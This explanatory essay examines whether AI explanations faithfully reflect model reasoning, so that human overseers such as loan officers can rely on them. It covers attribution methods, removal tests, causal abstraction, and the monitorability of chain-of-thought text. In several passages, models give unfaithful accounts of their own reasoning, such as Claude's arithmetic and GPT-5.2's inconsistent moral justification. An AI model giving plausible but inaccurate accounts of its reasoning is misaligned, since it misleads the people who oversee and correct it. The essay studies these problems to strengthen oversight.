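# Fidelity of explanations to model reasoning as a basis for human oversight

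## What is an explanation supposed to do for the person overseeing an AI system?

Banks, hospitals and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide whether to grant a loan, whether a brain scan shows a haemorrhage or which applicants to interview. In many of these settings, a person has to approve the system's recommendation before it is acted on. That person often has only the case file and an explanation of how the system reached its output. The explanation may be a list of factors with scores, a paragraph of prose, or the text that the system wrote while working.

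*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely or less severe, which is a stricter test than whether a person took some action.

An explanation can help with both parts only if it reflects what actually produced the output and the person can understand it and act on what it reveals. The first condition is fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness.

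### From input to output

Developers train most modern AI models instead of writing their rules by hand. They start with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run it on examples whose right answers they know. A training procedure repeatedly compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. For a lender, the examples would be past loans and the answer would be whether the borrower repaid. If the finished model penalises missed payments, it does so because that reduced its errors on past loans, not because anyone wrote a rule about them.

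The model takes the applicant's details as numbers and does arithmetic on them. In a neural network, the design behind most current systems, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the results and passes on a new set. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and the last layer gives the output, which for a loan might be a single score. Language models produce text in the same way. They turn the text so far into numbers, compute the next fragment, add it to the text and repeat.

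Some models are simple enough to read. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the weights can work out how much an input, such as a missed payment, contributed. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call such models self-interpretable because they serve as their own explanations. They note that some researchers consider readable models less accurate, while Rudin, whom they cite, argues that this is often untrue and that high-stakes decisions should avoid an opaque model unless no readable one can match it.

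The designers of a large neural network can print every parameter and activation without finding a reason for its output. In a network that assesses loan applicants, for example, the effect of one missed payment depends on the other inputs and passes through many unlabeled intermediate numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that activations hold rich information about a computation, but a person looking at them sees only lists of numbers, so the paper presents a tool that translates them into sentences. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the company's own model, Claude, acknowledges that the strategies a model learns in training are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

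Researchers disagree about how long this will hold. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), as a working hypothesis, that most individual units, or neurons, are understandable even in very large networks, and that people misread the early evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that can help with safety within 18 months, as Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Even if Cammarata is right, a loan officer with a queue of files will not examine neurons and will need a shorter account of the computation.

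### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. For a loan model, it might be a bar chart with "debt ratio" at the top. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, as fitting a simple, readable model to predict what the complex model does on cases close to the one being explained. The scores come from the simple model, so they describe the complex model only as well as the simple one imitates it, and only for those nearby cases.

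A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have flipped the output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of missing a train that you would have caught had you reached the platform 15 minutes earlier. A loan applicant may well prefer this kind of explanation, since it identifies something they could change. It need not reveal how the model works internally, so a company can also keep its methods private.

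Language models introduced explanations in prose. A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards its answer, and a self-explanation is the model's account of why it produced its output. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates a self-explanation by the same process as its predictions, without access to information about how it made them. A chain of thought is somewhat more likely to reflect the model's reasoning, because the answer comes after it and can build on it. But models also do work that they never write down, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

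The overseer often does not see the chain of thought itself. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) orders what an observer might see by its distance from the computation: activations, raw reasoning text, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation in an interface or report. Each step can lose information or add distortion. A summary may drop the model's hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The text in the interface may be written for clarity, company policy or persuasion. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on activations and raw reasoning, so they did not measure how often summaries cause these problems. The possibility should still worry anyone who decides which cases need a second look, because they would be looking for the hedges that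 a summary may drop.

### Fidelity, plausibility and correctness

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is accurate. Correctness is whether the output itself is right, such as whether a loan applicant should have been approved. The three are easy to confuse, and examples help to distinguish them.

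Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude adds 36 and 59. Claude correctly answered 95 and, when asked how, described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But the researchers found that one path inside the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give the answer. Claude's explanation was plausible, but its fidelity to the model's reasoning was poor. The researchers guess that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

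A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong output. If a clerk drops a digit from an applicant's income and the model recommends refusal because the income is too low, that explanation is accurate but the recommendation is mistaken. Plausible reasoning can also be wrong. In a test by Li and colleagues, a model's analysis of computer code included the claim that certain characters would cause a memory overflow. A jury of three language models, all given the reference answer, unanimously accepted the analysis, but human reviewers rejected it as technically incorrect.

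A faithful explanation may look absurd. If a loan model gave weight to the hour at which people applied, most loan officers would think an explanation that listed the hour was a malfunction. That explanation might still be very useful to them, because it would reveal a factor they didn't expect the model to use.

Plausibility varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a medical explanation full of technical terms that convinces a layperson but that a doctor recognises as flawed. Fidelity does not depend on the reader, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to assess fidelity through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

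The faithfulness of an explanation matters because people act on it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer who uses one to find the irrelevant feature behind an error. An unfaithful explanation can mislead both. In lending, the applicant may also see the explanation, since US law requires creditors to give the principal reasons for a refusal.

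### NIST's four principles

The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues sets out four principles for AI systems that are supposed to be explainable:

1. **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
3. **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
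4. **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

A clear but entirely fictional explanation would satisfy the first two. The third is another term for fidelity, which Phillips and colleagues distinguish from decision accuracy, or whether the system's judgment is right. They also accept that the third conflicts with the second, since a detailed account may be hard to follow, while a short one leaves things out, sometimes for good reason. Their example is a tornado warning that tells people to take action without explaining why the forecasters issued it.

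Phillips and colleagues illustrate the fourth principle with a system that identifies bird species. The system should report the problem and not name a species if someone gives it a picture of an apple, which is outside its domain, or a picture of a bird that is too blurry for it to reach its confidence threshold.

An overseer needs a faithful explanation to learn what drove an output, and a confidence figure to help judge whether the system is reliable on that sort of case. Suppose, extending NIST's apple example, that the system labels the apple "robin" and accurately reports that a red patch drove the answer. The explanation is faithful, but the answer is wrong, and the overseer can't learn from the explanation alone whether the system is reliable on such pictures. Now suppose that the picture does show a robin, and that the system is highly confident and usually right when it is, but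 that its confidence comes from the garden feeder in the background. A faithful explanation would reveal this, but a confidence figure would not.

### A loan refusal

In this invented example, a lender's model scores each application and recommends refusal at 0.50 or more. One applicant scores 0.80, and a loan officer must sign the decision. The explanation on the officer's screen lists two factors that influenced the score, the applicant's debt ratio (debts relative to income) and a missed payment. It omits the applicant's postcode, which also influenced the score.

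Phillips and colleagues quote a comparison between faithful explanations and the courtroom promise to tell "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". Everything on the screen is true, but the explanation doesn't tell the whole truth. The tornado warning is also incomplete, but people would take shelter with or without the meteorology. The officer might well decide differently after learning about the postcode, which reflects where an applicant lives rather than how they handle money.

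The officer could approve the recommendation, correct it, reject it or escalate the case. Approval is the easiest to do badly, because someone who understands nothing about an output can still satisfy a rule that requires only a yes or a no, as Lumbroso observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). Lumbroso does not object to quick approval in itself, since it can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. The danger is text presented as an explanation that serves mainly to secure approval. To sign the refusal for good reasons, the officer needs to know which factors mattered, especially any that should not have.

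To correct an output, the overseer has to find the fault, so the explanation has to show where to look. If the missed payment is a bookkeeping error, the officer can check the account, fix the record and run the model again. A fault in the model's own logic is harder to find this way. In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested whether people could spot both kinds of error in credit decisions and found that the effect of an explanation varied with the type of error. In the invented case, the two listed factors would help an officer check for bad data but not for a fault in the model's logic.

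Rejecting the recommendation here means lending against the model's advice, so the officer needs grounds strong enough to outweigh a score of 0.80. The officer would naturally ask what the score would have been without the postcode, but can't tell from the explanation whether it would still have been above 0.50.

An officer needs to know less to escalate a file, meaning to pass it to a more senior reviewer. The officer only has to see that something may be wrong, and for that depends on warning signs, either a factor that looks out of place or an indication that the model is unsure or outside its range. Here the explanation has left out the factor that would have looked out of place. The score doesn't make up for the omission, because 0.80 is well past the threshold but doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that refusal is right. Separate evidence is needed to establish the model's calibration,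 which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

More careful reading would not help the officer. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Here the first is missing, because the officer never receives the information about the postcode. Gaube and colleagues also describe a second layer of oversight, in which staff watch a system's results in aggregate over days or weeks. Those staff might notice a pattern of refusals by neighbourhood, but by then the officer would have signed this refusal and probably many others.

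The officer may not need to know what moved the model if they could have reached the decision from the file alone. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. If a high debt ratio and a missed payment justify refusal under the lender's own policy, the refusal stands whatever the model did with the postcode. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and the loan case suggests why. An officer who is unsure about the file will rely on the model's 0.80, which depends partly on the postcode.

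## What does it mean for an explanation to mirror a model's reasoning?

Suppose a loan officer sees an explanation that attributes an applicant's score of 0.80 to a debt ratio and a missed payment. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on the definition used. A causal definition requires that the factors it names produced the score. A predictive definition requires that someone who reads it can predict the model's outputs on related cases. A structural definition requires that its steps correspond to steps in the model's computation. An explanation can meet one definition and fail another, so a lender buying a "faithful" explanation tool should ask which definition the seller tested.

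### Factors that produced the output

The natural way to test whether a factor affects a model's output is to change that factor, hold the rest of the case fixed and see whether the output changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) take this view of explanation in general in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. For them, explaining an event means identifying what made the difference to it and being able to say what would have happened if things had been different.

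In the invented loan case, the debt ratio, the missed payment and the postcode all influenced the score, but the explanation leaves out the postcode. It passes a test of whether the factors it names influenced the score, but fails one that requires it to name every factor that did. People who call an explanation causally faithful may mean either standard, and an officer worried about discrimination needs the fuller one.

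An explanation can also describe a real cause at the wrong level of detail. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) borrows an example from the philosopher Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. "It pecked because the target was crimson" wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet one. Similarly, if a model penalised missed payments in every month, blaming a refusal on "a missed payment in March" would mislead the applicant.

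### Predicting related outputs

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. The paper gives an example where an explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed to do this. The model had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to let the vehicle continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect the same choice with the men and women swapped, but in that version GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men.

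This definition has the advantage of not requiring anyone to look inside the model, but an explanation can give good predictions for the wrong reasons. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A second model that used race could therefore reproduce most of the predictions, but an explanation based on it would wrongly give race as the reason for them, since the original model never used race.

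The opposite error could occur in lending. If incomes differ by neighbourhood, an explanation that names income might predict refusals well even though the model is using the postcode. The officer would then see a respectable factor instead of a troubling one.

A causally accurate explanation may also be useless for prediction. Rudin shows two maps of the image regions that mattered to a classifier, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. A viewer learns which part of the image the network used, but not how the network used it.

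### Steps that match the computation

Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it actually used a different method. Someone who believed Claude's account would still predict its other sums, as long as Claude adds correctly, because both methods give the same totals. The account therefore counts as unfaithful only if fidelity is defined in terms of the steps a model takes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make a similar complaint about the attribution method LIME, which gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, even if they work differently inside.

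No readable explanation could list every step in a large network. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a much shorter description is nevertheless true of the computation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose that a researcher suspects it of adding the first two and then adding the third. If so, some group of units should hold the sum of the first two, and the researcher can test a candidate group as follows:

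1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activations of the candidate group.
3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but overwrite the group's activations with the recorded ones.

If the group holds the sum of the first two numbers, it now holds 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the network does not use the group. An output of 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 would suggest that the group holds only the first number.

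Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention. One success proves little, but if the outputs match for every pair of inputs, and a similar test locates the third number, the two-step description is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the general condition, which in words is:

*translate(run(network with a change)) = run(description with the matching change)*

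The description must be accurate about what the network would do if we changed it, as well as what it normally does. If we change the network, run it and translate the result into the description's terms, we must get the same answer as if we had made the matching change in the description and run that.

Trained networks rarely match the description on every swap, so researchers often report the share of swaps on which they do. The best description may also differ between layers. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At a given layer, the model might still hold the three numbers separately, have added two of them, or have computed the full sum. The paper tests each possibility as a separate hypothesis at each layer.

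The weak point is the translation between activations and the algorithm, because a flexible enough translation can find a match anywhere, just as an elaborate enough codebook can "decode" any text into any message. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. They also matched untrained language models, whose parameters were still random, to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The results of the swaps matched the algorithm's 100% of the time, even though the models could not do the task.

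Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which are weighted sums of activations. That restriction assumes networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prefer not to make this assumption and want experiments to settle which translations are useful. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the best approach to the problem is through generalisation and prediction, which would bring the structural definition closer to the predictive one. For now, a claim that an explanation matches a network's steps means little unless the researchers state which translations they allowed.

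### Plausibility and degrees of fidelity

None of these definitions depends on whether a reader finds the explanation convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers had often confused how convincing an explanation is with how faithful it is to the model's reasoning, and that this confusion is dangerous. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending may treat the accompanying explanation as the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

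Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not ask people to rate fidelity, because people who need an explanation don't already understand the model and can only report whether the explanation sounds right. They also conclude that researchers should not infer fidelity from better decisions by users. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights did not reflect the model's reasoning. A lender might find such a tool useful, but a loan officer who copied the highlighted words into a refusal letter would be giving the applicant invented reasons.

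Tests of fidelity have problems of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing ones relied on three assumptions, which they do not necessarily endorse:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that gives similar outputs on similar inputs has reasoned similarly about them.
- Each part of the input contributes independently of the others.

Claude's addition is a counterexample to the first assumption, because the schoolbook method would give the same totals by different reasoning. A loan model would violate the third assumption if it gave a missed payment more weight when the applicant's debts were high. An accurate explanation may therefore fail a test because the test's assumption is wrong.

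Jacovi and Goldberg also object to classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and a researcher who looks for inputs on which the two diverge can expect to find some. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions.

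Rudin objects to partial fidelity because the user of an explanation that is right 90% of the time can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. That is a serious problem for the officer, who has one file to sign. An average over thousands of files would help a lender choose between tools, but the officer needs evidence about cases like this one. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring fidelity for particular regions of the input, or even single inputs, which would provide that evidence if researchers could do it reliably.

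### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

Rudin also argues that no explanation of a complex model can be completely faithful. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the original's behaviour. If it were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original, which nobody would then need. Any less faithful explanation must be wrong somewhere. This is one reason Rudin prefers readable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use and that has more than 130 inputs.

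The argument works well against a second model meant to replace the first everywhere, but a description can be exactly right and still be smaller than what it describes. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with a network of 13 variables and a logical circuit of seven, which checks whether two pairs of inputs are either both matched or both mismatched. The circuit satisfies their condition exactly, even though four of the network's variables have no counterpart in it. Rudin could reply that anyone who has the circuit should use it and discard the network, and that seems right, but such a circuit is hard to find. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that producing explanations that are both readable and exact is computationally intractable for most complex models.

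Rudin's argument is weaker against explanations of single decisions. A statement of what one applicant's score would have been without the postcode applies only to that applicant, so it can be exactly true without being a copy of the model.

Philosophers of science have disputed the other half of the argument, that an inexact explanation is a bad one. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that explanation models use different algorithms from the models they explain and sometimes disagree with them, but argues that scientific models also misrepresent their subjects and people still learn a great deal from them. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they never interacted. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume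 and temperature are related.

Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed it. Sullivan applies an account of idealisation in which a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result. She finds that leading attribution and counterfactual methods often fail this standard, so the philosophical reply defends simplified explanations in principle, but not these popular methods.

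The loan explanation resembles the nitrogen model. It omits a factor that made a difference, which makes the applicant's own conduct seem to blame. The officer also doesn't know where the simplification breaks down, whereas physicists know to switch to other equations at high pressure. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that local approximations of a model are often misleading outside their domain and may give false assurance.

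Oh defends imperfect explanations on different grounds. In science, an explanation of a model can suggest a hypothesis about nature, such as a link between a gene and a disease, which researchers then test with experiments that can catch the errors. Even then, the gain may be modest. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful description of a reliable model gives only a weak understanding of the phenomenon, limited to relevant features and their probabilistic connections. Oh's defence doesn't apply to the loan officer, who wants to know about the model itself and has no experiment to run.

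### Four properties of written reasoning

For language models, the candidate explanation is often the chain of thought. Li and colleagues distinguish four properties that people tend to conflate when they call such text transparent.

| Property | What it asks | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the observer see any reasoning text? | The developer discloses the text |
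| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the output? | Activations encode what a step says, and that encoding contributes causally to the output |
| Monitorability | Can a particular observer detect a particular behaviour? | The observer beats a simple baseline on new cases |
| Localizability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism for the behaviour? | Intervening on a small part of the network changes the behaviour predictably |

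Visibility is the easiest property to establish but the least informative, since a model can display reasoning that had nothing to do with its answer. An observer may lack the expertise to judge faithful text, or may not need it, for instance when they can spot a bad answer from the answer alone. A behaviour may also have a cause that is spread too widely through the network for researchers to isolate.

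Li and colleagues ran two case studies. In one, a monitor failed despite some causal evidence of faithfulness, and in the other, a monitor succeeded while faithfulness remained unverified. They make a point about evidence and do not conclude that faithfulness and successful monitoring are fully independent. If a monitor misses errors and its developers blame unfaithful text, they may spend months making models write more when the problem was the monitor's inability to evaluate the text.

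### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 report by Barez and colleagues, argues that a model's written reasoning often diverges from its hidden computation and misrepresents how the model reached its conclusion, according to Šekrst's summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Li and colleagues report that about a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers Barez and colleagues surveyed treated the written reasoning as evidence of interpretability, with higher rates in fields such as medicine and autonomous systems.

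Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish text that rationalises an answer from text that is part of the computation. They argue that monitorability, rather than faithfulness, is what matters for monitoring a model as it runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also held in 2025 that text a model needs for a hard task is informative even when it is incomplete. The reasoning is that a model does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results to use them later, as a person does in long division.

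Šekrst describes work by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues that partly supports this. They found that answers depended more on the written reasoning in problems that required more computation and in models trained specifically to reason. Larger models without that training tended to reach their answers without relying on the reasoning they wrote.

The two sides are partly arguing about different properties. Barez and colleagues deny that the text is a faithful account of the computation, and Emmons and colleagues claim that an observer can use it to catch certain behaviours. Both can be right. A model that had to plan a long attack on a computer network might need to write out the plan, and a monitor could detect the plan even if the text never revealed why the model chose that network.

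How reassuring this is depends on the task and the model. A stronger model may not need to write out the steps that a weaker one does, and Claude Mythos 5.2 already does more without writing than its predecessors. If a language model made the loan recommendation from a handful of numbers, it could probably have done so without written reasoning, so the officer should not assume that the text had to contain the real grounds.

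### Which definition suits which task

An officer who signs a refusal needs causal fidelity, which includes leaving out nothing important. So does an officer who is considering overruling the model and wants to know whether the score depended on the postcode. An explanation that only predicted similar refusals could cite a factor that correlates with the postcode instead of the postcode itself.

Predictive fidelity is more useful to a manager who decides which kinds of application need close review. The manager has to predict what the model will do across many applications, and can tolerate some ignorance of its inner workings if the predictions are accurate. They may stop being accurate when the population changes, because income and postcode may be correlated in one city but not in another.

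A structural explanation is most useful to developers who want to repair the model's logic, because it identifies which part of the computation to change. Few loan officers could use one directly, though they would benefit from the repair.

Monitorability may be enough for escalation, because a reviewer only needs a reliable sign that a case deserves a second look, not an explanation of the output. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a university that audits a tutoring assistant for giving in to false claims from authorities. Their evidence would justify using a monitor to flag answers swayed by such claims, in cases like those they tested, but not showing students the assistant's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answers.

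## How can we test whether the factors an explanation names drove the output?

A tester can check whether the factors an explanation names caused a loan refusal by removing them, running the model again and measuring how much the score changes. Researchers mostly apply this test to feature attributions, often from LIME and SHAP, which also work by changing the input and recording the model's output.

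### How LIME and SHAP assign scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain one refusal, it goes through four steps:

1. Make thousands of altered copies of the application.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy more weight the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few factors, to the recorded scores.

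The weights in the formula are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model behaves in a complicated way even on inputs close to the case, there may be no faithful formula of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which adapts Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. To explain an applicant's score, SHAP starts from the model's average score, adds the applicant's details one at a time and records how much each one moves the score. Those amounts can depend on the order in which the details are added, so SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose a model adds 0.30 only when an applicant has both high debts and a missed payment. Whichever detail is added second gets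 the whole 0.30, so after averaging each gets 0.15.

SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Most models can't run with details missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other applicants. It usually assumes that the factors are independent, which is rarely true of debts, income and neighbourhood.

### Removing the named factors

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for testing which parts of a text a language model had relied on. They work equally well for a loan application:

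*comprehensiveness = original score − score with the named factors removed*

*sufficiency = original score − score with only the named factors kept*

A faithful list of factors scores high on comprehensiveness, because the model relied on those factors, and low on sufficiency, because it relied on little else. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means that the factors were sufficient.

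In the invented loan case, the explanation names the debt ratio and the missed payment. The lender refuses at 0.50 or more, and a tester gets these results, which are also invented:

| Change to the application | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Refuse |
| Remove the debt ratio | 0.66 | Refuse |
| Remove the missed payment | 0.80 | Refuse |
| Remove both | 0.66 | Refuse |
| Keep only those two | 0.52 | Refuse |
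| Remove the postcode | 0.45 | Approve |

Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.66 = 0.14, all of it from the debt ratio. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. The score therefore falls twice as far when the tester removes all the factors the explanation left out as when the tester removes all those it named. The explanation left out the factor that mattered most, the postcode. Removing it alone lowers the score by 0.35 and is the only change in the table that reverses the refusal.

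Keeping only the two named factors removes the postcode along with the rest of the file, including details that count in the applicant's favour, such as a long employment record. The score is therefore 0.52 rather than 0.45. Because 0.52 is still a refusal, a tester who checked only whether the two factors led to the same decision would wrongly pass the explanation.

Neither measure has an agreed pass mark, so DeYoung and colleagues compared each method with a random ranking of the words. On film reviews, LIME's rankings averaged 0.19 for comprehensiveness and 0.09 for sufficiency, against 0.06 and 0.33 for random ones, which shows that LIME had found words the model used. Explanations from another method, which reads off the weights a network gives to different words, were more plausible than LIME's, in that they agreed better with the passages people had marked as evidence. But they scored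 lower on comprehensiveness, so they were less faithful by that measure.

### Why removal can mislead

A tester has to replace a debt ratio with another number rather than delete it, because the model requires a value. Using zero tests how the score would change if the applicant had no debts, while using the average tests how it would change if the applicant had an ordinary debt ratio. Either replacement could also produce an impossible applicant, such as one with large loans, a low income and no debts relative to income. The training data would contain no such applicants, so the score may change because the combination of values is strange.

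*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) criticizes common removal tests for not checking whether the model was trained on inputs with parts removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts what happens when the input is changed and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. A lender could meet the second condition by training its model on some applications with details missing.

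Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may rely more on what it learned in training than on the text in front of it, in which case removing words may not change its output. The altered text may also contain patterns that the model can exploit.

Correlated factors can make a test hard to interpret even when the altered input is realistic, because one factor can stand in for another. Removing the missed payment left the score at 0.80. The model may ignore missed payments, or the file could also contain a credit rating that the missed payment had already lowered. In the second case, the payment influenced the score through the rating, and removing the payment alone would not undo that. A tester can't distinguish the two cases from the score of 0.80.

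One remedy is to treat related factors as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual factors can fail even on very simple models with a single group of correlated factors, and that scores for groups can succeed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies this to lending by replacing each block of related details as a whole. Group scores are less precise, so if the credit card block counts against an applicant, the lender still doesn't know whether the reason is a high balance, a low limit or the share of the limit in use.

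The result also depends on the choice of measure. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a court judgment for debt, and an applicant has two. An explanation that names only one of them gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero, because one judgment is enough for refusal. It also gets the worst possible comprehensiveness score, because removing that judgment leaves the other. Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A third measure, infidelity, can also reverse the ranking given by either of them. It compares the changes in output that an explanation's scores predict with the changes that occur.

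Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice can't be neutral and has to be justified by how the explanation will be used. Sufficiency seems more useful to the loan officer, because a high score is a sign that the list is missing something important. Comprehensiveness would matter more to an applicant who wants to know whether the stated reasons made any difference.

### When methods disagree

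Two methods can also explain the same output differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial for which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model. They used data from COMPAS, the US tool for predicting rearrest, and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, meaning that factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on the German data, which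 has more factors to rank. When the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do.

Recent work on credit models has found the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors, but LIME's top factor ranked eleventh in SHAP. *XALIGN* (2026) found that even two ways of computing SHAP scores did not fully agree about the effect of an applicant's age. SHAP scores can also change with the form of the data. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) sorted one numerical factor into bands without changing the model. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP scores changed a lot while the predicted class stayed the same. The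 rankings hardly moved, so it is safer for an officer to rely only on the order of the factors than on the size of their scores.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. LIME describes how the score changes when this applicant's details change slightly, while SHAP compares the applicant with an average. A factor could raise the score relative to the average even if small changes to it have little effect. But an officer who sees one bar chart doesn't know which of these it shows, and a lender that runs several methods could choose the list of factors that is easiest to defend.

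### Explanations that miss or conceal the model's behaviour

Some methods produce convincing explanations that barely depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a neural network, and ran two checks:

- They replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the highlights before and after.
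- They trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its highlights with those from a properly trained network.

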